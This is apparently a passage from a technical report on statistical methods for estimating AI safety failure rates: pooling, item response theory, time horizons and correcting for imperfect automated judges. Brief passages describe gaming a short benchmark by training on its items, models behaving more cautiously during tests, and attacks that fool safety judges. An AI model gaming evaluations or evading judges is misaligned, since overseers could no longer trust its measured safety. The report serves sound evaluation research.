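Three failures in 10 are unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of three or more would be roughly 1 in 9,000, and the chance of this happening in at least one of 50 such categories would be only 0.6%. The category is almost certainly worse than average, and may be much worse than the fitted estimate implies. The fitted model gives a 95% interval of 1.5% to 12.9%, while the Wilson interval from the category's own results is 10.8% to 60.3%. Even if the true rate were 5.8%, the chance of three or more failures would be below 2%.

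The estimate is low because the prior carries as much weight as 50 attempts, while the data contain only 10. The prior also gives a failure rate above 30% a probability of about three in a billion. The tester learned the prior from categories with low failure rates, which in effect assumes that no category has a high one.

A tester can detect the problem with a posterior check, which simulates many benchmarks from the fitted model and measures how often they are as extreme as the real one. Here, about 6% of simulated benchmarks have at least one category with three or more failures. This is higher than the 0.6% above because the prior allows some categories to have failure rates well above 1%. A 6% result is a warning, but many testers would not act on it. Running more attempts in the suspicious category gives better evidence. If 30 of the next 100 attempts failed, the fitted estimate for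 that category would rise to 20%.

Another remedy is a prior that allows for outliers. The mixture prior in the table below assumes that the failure rates of 95% of categories follow the Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution and that the other 5% of categories are equally likely to have any failure rate.

| Failures in 10 attempts | Raw rate | Beta(0.5, 49.5) prior | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
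| 1 | 10% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 30% | 5.8% | 28% |

The mixture leaves the estimates for ordinary categories almost unchanged and barely pulls the outlier's estimate toward them, because three failures in ten are far more likely in an unrestricted category. A heavier-tailed prior, such as a Student's t distribution in place of a normal one, works in a similar way. But the mixture also requires the tester to assume what share of categories are outliers. If the tester assumes 1% instead of 5%, the estimate for 3 failures in 10 drops from 28% to 18%, and testers can't tell which share is right from a benchmark with one odd category. They should therefore print the raw count, 3 of 10, beside any fitted figure.

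### Exchangeability

Pooling the categories under one prior assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the tester's predictions before seeing the results. The true failure rates may still differ widely, but the tester has no reason beforehand to expect a higher rate in any particular category than in another.

Hand-picked hard prompts break this assumption, because whoever picked them expected the model to fail on them. Suppose 40 categories contain ordinary requests with a true failure rate of 0.5%, and 10 contain prompts that made an earlier model fail and have a true rate of 20%. A single Beta prior matched to the mean and variance of all 50 rates has a mean of 4.4% and a strength of about 6. An ordinary category with no failures in 10 attempts then gets an estimate of 1.6%, about three times its true rate. A hand-picked category with 2 failures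 in 10 attempts gets an estimate of 14%, below its true rate of 20%.

If the tester knows which prompts were chosen for their difficulty, the statistical model can give them a separate prior mean, but each prior is then estimated from fewer categories.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software package for partial pooling. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The models group repeated answers by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain. They work with the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and usually assume that the groups at each level follow a bell curve centred on the value for the level above. According to the paper, the method can handle fewer than 20 results per evaluation. The paper's demonstrations measure capability rather than safety.

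One demonstration used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The fitted success rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare their 95% intervals with bars of one standard error. Ordinary 95% intervals from the same counts are almost identical to theirs, because pooling has little effect when each group has thousands of answers.

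The overall score changes more. The plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the fitted overall rate is about midway between the rates for the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues call the plain average an overestimate, but the two figures measure different things, since the plain average weights every question equally and the fitted rate weights every domain equally. Neither is right for deployment unless the mix of questions users ask happens to match its weighting.

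Their priors would need to be chosen carefully in a safety test. In the same demonstration, the prior gives a 95% chance that a typical domain's odds of success differ from the average by less than 22%, yet the odds for reasoning were about six times the odds for coding. The demonstration had thousands of answers, which easily overrode the prior. With 10 attempts per harm category, the same prior would pull nearly every category's estimate close to the average.

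The shape of the assumed distribution matters. In another demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on GAIA, a test in which AI agents answer questions using tools, and collected 11,650 results on 165 tasks. On most tasks, the agents either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, was estimated to predict new data more accurately than a simpler model without separate rates for each task. Harm categories may show the same pattern if a chatbot refuses nearly everything but has a few consistent weaknesses.

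*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) later used the package to compare hierarchical models with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior also keeps wrong estimates stable.

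### Grouping prompts by similarity

Many benchmarks have no labels showing which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the groups from the prompts' text. They convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content, then cluster prompts with similar lists. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, and the overall estimate is the plain average of the cluster rates. The right number of clusters is unknown, so they try many different numbers and give more weight to those that explain the results better.

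They tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source security scanner, against two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, with 25 runs of each set. Clustering reduced the average cross-validation error, measured on results left out of the fit, by 4% to 73%. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

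Clustering can also change which model looks safer. In one attack set, the raw attack success rates were 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. Clustering changed them to 26% and 24%. When Llewellyn and colleagues used groups that people had labelled, the rates were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. Much of this change comes from counting each cluster once, however many prompts it contains, so the estimates depend on how the prompts are divided into clusters. The intervals don't fully reflect that uncertainty. For Pythia on another attack set, two ways of measuring similarity gave intervals of 64% to 69% and 70% to 76%, which don't overlap.

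The method also assumes that similar prompts produce failures equally often. If one rewording gets past a chatbot's refusals and nine close variants don't, the shared rate doesn't show which one works. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest extending the method to let rates vary within a cluster.

### Repeated answers and early stopping

If answers are easy to collect, a tester can collect many for each prompt instead of pooling results across prompts. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study by Kher and colleagues, gives every prompt an independent prior, so results on one prompt never change the estimate for another. Keeping the estimates separate matters for results like GPT-4o mini's on JailbreakBench, where the average refusal rate was high but there was very probably at least one prompt that the model almost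 never refused.

Pooling could have obscured such a prompt. If a prompt produces 50 harmful answers in 50 attempts, the Beta(0.5, 49.5) prior gives an estimated failure rate of 50.5%, while the Jeffreys prior, which Longjohn and colleagues used on JailbreakBench, gives 99%. They chose the Jeffreys prior because they weakly expected each prompt to have either a very high or a very low refusal rate.

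The 2026 version also shows that one attempt per task can be misleading. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent failed 4 of 15 tasks in a single run but solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated attempts. To save money, Kher and colleagues gave more attempts to the prompts whose status was least certain. This saved nothing when the aim was to count the JailbreakBench prompts with a refusal rate above 95%, because nearly every prompt needed many answers to confirm such a high rate. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it reduced the number of answers needed by 54% to 84%.

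*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) combines early stopping with partial pooling. The software, also from the AI Security Institute, ends testing when the 97% interval for a rate is narrower than a width the tester chose, or when more data barely narrow it. It applies this rule to single questions and to whole groups of questions. Pilditch validated it in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials, by running every trial and recording where the rule would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

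None of those settings resembled a safety test with rare failures. The three with pass-or-fail scores had success rates of about 5%, 50% and 83%, and the chosen width was 5 percentage points. For a single rate with a uniform prior, 68 attempts without a failure are enough to reach that width, although the true failure rate could still be several percent. Pilditch therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the chosen width when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In the single-rate case, this raises the requirement to 348 attempts.

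The adjustment applies only at the low end of the scale because it is meant to catch rare successes at dangerous tasks. A safety tester would therefore need to score each harmful answer as a success. If the tester scored refusals as successes, a model that refused 99.5% of requests would score too high for the adjustment to apply.

The rule also depends on the questions within a group being exchangeable and asked in random order. If the easy questions come first, testing may stop before the hard ones. Pilditch recommends splitting groups more finely when their questions differ in known ways. The rule guarantees a narrow interval, but that interval can miss the true rate more often than its nominal level implies. In one simulation with moderate variation between questions, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch warns that coverage may also be too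 low for rates near 0% and 100%.

### Estimating the worst group

A decision to release a model may depend on the failure rate in its worst category, and the estimates with the lowest total error are poorly suited to finding that rate. If true rates follow the Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution, their standard deviation across categories is 1.4 percentage points. With 10 attempts per category, the raw rates exaggerate this spread, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the pooled estimates understate it, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

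This affects the extremes even when the prior is exactly right. Among 50 categories drawn from that distribution, the highest true failure rate has a median of 6%. The highest raw rate is at least 10% in 99% of tests, while the highest pooled estimate is 2.5% in more than half of them.

A pooled estimate can have a lower squared error than the raw rate even when it almost always understates the failure rate of a dangerous category. At a true failure rate of 10%, the pooled estimate has a typical error of 7.7 points, compared with 9.5 for the raw rate. But the pooled estimate averages 2.5% and exceeds the true rate in only about 1 test in 7,000, while the raw rate is at least as high as the true rate in 65% of tests. When the true rate is above 14%, the raw rate also has the lower squared error.

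A tester can estimate the highest failure rate among the categories by drawing one plausible rate for each category from the fitted model, recording the highest, and repeating this thousands of times. Longjohn and colleagues estimate the worst prompt's rate this way. If the prior is right, the recorded maximums have the correct spread, unlike the highest pooled estimate.

The result still depends on how the prior treats outliers. Suppose a developer will release a model only if no category is likely to have a failure rate above 10%. For the category with 3 failures in 10, the Beta(0.5, 49.5) prior gives a 10% chance that the rate exceeds this limit, and the mixture prior gives an 82% chance.

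## Safety scores estimated from a subset of test items

Running several thousand prompts on every new model is slow and can be expensive, and many of the prompts do little to distinguish models because nearly all models pass them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can estimate a model's score from a few well-chosen prompts. It uses other models' answers to the same prompts, unlike partial pooling, which uses results from other groups of prompts.

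### How item response theory works

Each prompt is an item with two properties. Its difficulty, b, is the point on the scale at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises around that point. Each model has a latent score θ on the same scale, which the tester can't observe directly and has to infer. In the usual version, the two-parameter logistic model, the chance of passing is

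P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In a safety test, passing usually means refusing a harmful request. A blunt request that almost every model refuses is an easy item, and a disguised one that most models answer is a difficult item.

The tester first calibrates the items by collecting many models' answers to all of them and fitting every a, b and θ together. After that, any subset of the items is enough to estimate θ for a new model. A common prior for θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which pulls the estimate toward the average model much as smoothing pulls a raw rate toward a prior mean. The most probable θ is then the solution of

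θ = Σ a(x − P)

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the sum runs over the items the model answered.

Suppose half the items in a benchmark have a difficulty of −1, half have a difficulty of 1, and all have a discrimination of 1.5. The table shows four models that each answered ten items of a single difficulty.

| Items answered | Raw pass rate | Estimated θ | Predicted pass rate on the whole benchmark |
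|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy | 70% | −0.36 | 42% |
| 10 difficult | 70% | 1.31 | 79% |
| 10 easy | 100% | 0.86 | 70% |
| 10 difficult | 100% | 2.18 | 92% |

The first two models have the same raw pass rate, but their predicted rates differ by 37 percentage points. Passing every easy item gives a lower estimate than passing 7 out of 10 difficult ones.

The adjustment is much smaller when every model answers the same items. The formula then uses a model's answers only to add up the discriminations of the items it passed, so passing a difficult item counts no more than passing an easy one with the same discrimination. If all the discriminations are equal, θ ranks the models in the same order as raw pass rate.

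### Choosing which items to use

An item provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about θ, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing it. This is largest when P is 50%. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit when P is 50% and only 0.04 when P is 99%.

An adaptive test uses this formula to find the most informative item at the current estimate of θ, gives the model that item, updates the estimate and repeats. Raw pass rates on those items are not comparable between models, because a safer model gets harder items. A fixed short test instead gives every model the same items, chosen to be informative for many models.

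Both approaches neglect rare failures. Prompts that a model passes 99% of the time provide little information about θ, so the test tends to leave them out. But these prompts may account for most of a usually safe model's failures. Testers also drop items that every model in the calibration set passed, though a new model could fail one of them.

### Two studies of safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed six benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 models. They set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten in the same order as their raw scores on the full benchmark. They repeated this 70 to 100 times for each benchmark. The table shows roughly how many adaptively chosen items they needed for a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means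 an identical order, and how well the raw pass rate ranked the models using the same number of random items.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Correlation, adaptive test | Correlation, raw rate on random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
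| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On SafetyBench the adaptive test had still not reached 0.90 when they stopped the search, while random items reached it at about 556.

The improvement came from choosing the items, and estimating θ added little. When Spagliardi and colleagues picked items at random, ranking the models by θ was about as accurate as ranking them by raw pass rate on AIR-Bench. It was less accurate on WMDP, where the correlation with 78 items was 0.80 for θ and 0.86 for the raw rate. The comparison somewhat favours the raw rate, because the target ranking was also based on raw scores.

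They also argue that θ separates models whose raw scores are all close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models score above 95%, and their θ values range from 1.19 to 6.06. But the raw counts already show a clear difference between scores of 95.7% and 99.9%, which correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure on 1,000 prompts. The logistic scale stretches small differences near 100% without adding any data.

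A subset of items can rank models correctly and still give inaccurate failure rates. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured the error in the score itself, using eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. They calibrated on a random 75% of the models, tested on the other 25%, and repeated this 20 times. They built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of three traits they found in the benchmarks. The typical errors were 4.7, 4.1 and 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.2, 4.8 and 6.7 for random sets of the same size.

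Those random sets were harder to beat than a raw pass rate, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues converted the results of both kinds of test into full scores with a regression fitted to the calibration models, which adds information about how other models scored. An unadjusted pass rate from 25 random prompts has a standard error of 8 percentage points when the true rate is 80%.

Adaptive tests had the largest advantage over random sets of items when the tests were very short. With ten items, their error was 18% to 34% lower than random sets' on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and at 50 items random sets did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

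Estimates with errors of 4 to 7 points can show large changes in a model during training, but they are too imprecise for a decision that depends on whether a model fails 1% or 4% of the time. The method may also save little money. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to run 29 models on all of SafetyBench and WMDP. They recommend the method for benchmarks that are expensive to score and that testers will reuse on many models.

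### Whether one score is enough

Both studies gave each model a single θ per benchmark. To test whether one score could cover all eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden traits that could explain the correlations between scores. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Their names for the three traits were refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

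The main conflict is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusal, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore raise its scores on the first two benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind.

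This also makes an average over the benchmarks hard to estimate from a few items. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, the rank correlation for 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than they got from any of their methods for choosing items. But the reversed average is easier to estimate because it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, and so measures strictness instead of safety.

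The evidence for the third trait is weaker. It comes from AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching each answer for set phrases, so their correlation may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only the finding of at least two traits as robust.

### Whether item properties stay fixed

The short tests work only if an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same for the new model as for the models used in calibration. Both studies checked this on models left out of the calibration, but they chose those models at random. The 192 models in the larger study include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, so most of the held-out Qwen models had closely related models in the calibration set. Neither study held out a whole family or tested only models released after those in the calibration set. Either would be closer to how a tester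 would use the method.

The items that discriminate best can differ even between random halves of the same set of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and recalculated their discrimination in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the fitted properties belong to the particular set of models and not to the items themselves.

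Training a model on the test items would cause a larger error, though neither study tried it. The model in the earlier example with a θ of −0.36 would pass 42% of the whole benchmark and about 12% of the difficult items. If its developer trained it on the ten difficult items in a short test, and it learned to refuse only those ten, the fitted estimate of θ would rise to 2.18 and the predicted pass rate to 92%. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, its true pass rate would rise by less than one point. The raw pass rate on a fresh random sample would barely change, because few of the sampled items would be among the ten. A fixed short test is especially vulnerable once its items are public, because there are so few to learn.

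A tester can look for this with a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is given its θ. Passing difficult items while failing easy ones is an improbable pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried the statistic on models instructed to be unusually cautious during a test. With a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught at least 80% of runs in which the caution applied only to some prompts, but only 35% when it applied to all prompts. They did not try it on models trained to evade detection.

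### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, uses a similar curve to summarise how well AI models complete tasks, mostly in software. Its measure of difficulty doesn't come from other models' results. It is the time t that a skilled person needs for the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve for each model as

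ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how quickly the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, which works out as 2^(α/β). In METR's latest account, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

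Even 50% horizons are imprecise. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors in the measure of how long humans take to do the tasks add to this uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

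A 99% horizon would be much less certain, because it depends heavily on the slope β. The 80% horizon is 1.39/β halvings below the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 4.60/β halvings below it. The table shows two possible slopes for a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 4.0 hours |
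| 99% | 8.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

Near the 50% horizon, a test contains many successes and failures on tasks of similar length, so the raw success rates there largely determine where the fitted curve crosses one half. Near the 99% horizon there are almost no failures, so the estimate depends on results from much longer tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. With only two parameters, the curve can't fit short and long tasks separately. According to METR, a model that improves on tasks near its 20% horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon because the fitted slope becomes flatter.

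METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. This is close to the 299 trials without a failure needed to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. The scoring would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Running the same tasks more often is no substitute for adding tasks, because a model's repeated attempts at a task often have the same result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted a task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same result 83% of the time. The logistic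 curve predicts about 60% if attempts are independent.

They also tested the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Using 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, they replaced the line with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out families of tasks better on all 12 measures. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. Both 99% horizons in the table fall within that range, where a small change in estimated ability can change the horizon a lot.

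## Failure counts made by an imperfect automated judge

Most of the estimates so far assume that every pass or failure label is correct. In a large test, the labels usually come from another language model, because people are too slow and expensive to read every answer. This automated judge misses some failures and flags some passes as failures. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of passes that it flags.

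Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of passes. In 100,000 answers, the judge would flag about 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 passes. The raw failure rate would be about 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate, with a 95% interval of 1.02% to 1.15%. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but a larger sample does not reduce the judge's error. A doubling of the true rate to 0.2% would also be hard to see, because the flagged share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%.

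*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true failure rate. The raw count is right only when the number of failures the judge misses equals the number of passes it wrongly flags. For this judge, that happens at a true failure rate of 9.1%. The count is too high below that rate and too low above it.

### Correcting the count

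If p is the true failure rate, the flagged share q is the sum of the failures that the judge catches and the passes that it wrongly flags:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

In the example this is (1.089% − 1%)/0.89, or 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

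A tester has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of answers labelled by both people and the judge. When failures are rare, q is barely larger than the FPR, so a small error in the FPR changes the corrected rate a lot. Estimating the FPR at 0.9% instead of 1% doubles the corrected rate to 0.21%, and estimating it at 1.1% makes the corrected rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, replaces negative results with zero. Its judge wrongly flagged 3 of 94 calibration items, so any flagged share below 3.2% gives an estimate of zero.

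*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, meaning that TPR − FPR is small. Because the correction divides by this difference, a small value magnifies every other error.

Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate. With n answers labelled only by the judge, and a calibration set of m₀ passes and m₁ failures, it is

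[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, the second term is the largest, so nearly all the human labels should go to passes. Even with 1,000 labelled passes, the standard error in the example is 0.35 percentage points, over three times the true rate. Ignoring the judge and counting failures among 1,000 human-labelled answers would give a standard error of 0.10 points.

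Lee and colleagues also work out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone. If the judge is right 99% of the time on both passes and failures, the correction is more precise only when the true failure rate is between about 1% and 99%. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the range is 17% to 83%. They checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which also compares answers. Improving on human labels is harder in safety tests with rare failures than on either of these benchmarks.

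### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) use the human labels in another way in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, their estimate is

the judge's average label over a large set + the average of (human label − judge label) over a small set

In the example, the first part averages 1.089% and the second −0.989%, which add up to 0.1%. The judge's expected average is added in the first part and subtracted in the second, so it cancels and leaves the expected human label. As long as both sets come from the same distribution, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge flags answers at random, though a poor judge makes it noisier.

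If the large set is big enough, nearly all the noise comes from the second part. The method then saves human labels when the difference between the human and judge labels varies less than the human labels do. For pass-or-fail labels, this roughly means that the judge must disagree with people less often than the chatbot fails. The judge in the example disagrees with people on about 1% of answers, ten times the failure rate.

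A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's labels by a weight in both parts of the estimate, so a weight of zero leaves only the human labels. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes its variance no higher than that of an estimate from human labels alone.

The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for the example judge, assuming 1,000 randomly chosen answers labelled by humans and a very large set labelled by the judge.

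| True failure rate | Human labels alone | Correction | Prediction-powered | Prediction-powered, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

With the best weight, 1,000 human labels are as useful as about 5,000 without a judge when the failure rate is 10%, but only as useful as about 1,080 when it is 0.1%.

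All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. If people wrongly mark one pass in 1,000 as a failure, a true failure rate of 0.1% will be measured as 0.2%, and none of the methods can detect the error.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

The judge would be far more useful if the tester knew its error rates exactly. In the 0.1% example, with 1,000 human labels and 100,000 judge labels, knowing the error rates instead of estimating them would cut the standard error from 0.096 percentage points to about 0.035. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also found a large gap between the two cases in experiments on real data.

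In *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to gain some of that advantage from partial knowledge. Their method uses a small set of answers labeled by both humans and the judge, a much larger set labeled only by the judge, and a plausible range for each of the judge's two error rates.

An answer labelled by both a human and the judge is a caught failure with probability p × TPR, a missed failure with probability p × (1 − TPR), a wrongly flagged pass with probability (1 − p) × FPR, or a correctly accepted pass with probability (1 − p) × (1 − FPR). An answer with only a judge label is flagged with probability q, from the formula above. The method chooses the p, TPR and FPR that make all the labels most probable, while keeping TPR and FPR within their ranges. Without those ranges, it is about as accurate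 as PPI++.

In the main experiments, each range is a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. The fit already uses those labels, so the ranges add no new information about the judge. A 75% interval should miss the true value about a quarter of the time, so both ranges should contain their true values in only about 56% of tests.

Shen and colleagues used three datasets. In two of them, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, a failure is a small language model's mistake in classifying an online comment. The third, SafeRLHF, is closer to a safety test because it has human safety labels for answers from the model Alpaca-7B. The constrained method's error was up to about 9% lower than PPI++'s. The reduction reached about 30% when the researchers grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately. Part of that gain came from sending more human labels to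 the groups where the judge was less certain. When they divided the labels in proportion to group size, the methods differed less on Jigsaw. In an earlier version of the study, with 50 human labels and 10,000 judge labels on Jigsaw, the failure rate estimated from human labels alone had the highest variance of the methods compared.

This result reverses when failures are rare. Shen and colleagues simulated a very good judge, with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, and ran each setting 1,000 times. The table compares the typical error of their method with that of a simple count, in percentage points, for 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

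| True failure rate | Constrained maximum likelihood | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 5.0 |

At a true rate of 1%, the constrained estimates averaged 1.8%, so the typical error of 7.7 points must come from a few runs whose estimates were dozens of points too high. At that rate, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the fit has no direct evidence about the judge's TPR. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the data may barely determine the estimate when the human sample contains few failures.

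Wrong ranges cause an error that more data can't remove. Shen and colleagues proved this for the strictest version of the method, which fixes the TPR and FPR at assumed values. They also found that, for small mistakes, equal errors in the TPR and FPR matter in the ratio p to 1 − p, where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a mistake in the FPR therefore matters 999 times as much as an equal mistake in the TPR. With 100 judge labels for every human label, an assumed FPR of 0.9% in the running example would push the estimate toward 0.2%, and an assumed FPR of 1.1% would push it toward 0.03%. The second mistake is more dangerous because it makes the chatbot's failure rate look less than a third as high as it is.

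Wider ranges reduce this risk but give up some precision. In the earlier version's simulations, narrow ranges centred far from the truth did as badly as PPI++ or worse, while ranges three times as wide did better. The earlier version also reports a test on Jigsaw with ranges centred on error rates measured on Hate Speech Offensive, and the method still had the lowest error. This was an easy test because the judge's FPR was similar on the two datasets, at 5.3% on one and 6.3% on the other. But a difference of one percentage point is still ten times a failure rate of 0.1%.

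### Judges on adversarial outputs

Testers often calibrate a judge on ordinary answers and then use it on answers produced by attacks, which can change both the failure rate and the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when only the failure rate changes, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. They simulated this by holding the test set's accuracy at 50% and varying the calibration set's from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only the correction stayed unbiased.

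Neither method works if the judge's error rates change. In the next table, the calibration answers have a failure rate of 0.1%, and the judge's TPR and FPR on them are the usual 90% and 1%. The attacked answers have a true failure rate of 20%.

| Judge on the attacked answers | Flagged share | Correction | Prediction-powered, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 90%, FPR 1% | 18.8% | 20% | 17.8% |
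| TPR 90%, FPR 30% | 42% | 46% | 41% |
| TPR 50%, FPR 1% | 10.8% | 11% | 9.8% |

Constrained maximum likelihood has the same weakness if its ranges come from ordinary answers and exclude the judge's true error rates under attack.

There is good evidence that these error rates change. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) report in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of the answers increased a safety judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the answers specifically to fool the judges, some judges passed every harmful one.

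*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four language models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many judges did little better than guessing. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. One judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to undisguised harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. A calibration set from one model may therefore be wrong for another, even under the same kind of attack.

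People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, so these accuracies don't apply to all the answers an attack produces. The labelled set left out the plain refusals that are easiest to judge, and a judge's false positive rate over all answers would probably be much lower. A tester therefore can't use these error rates in the correction formula.

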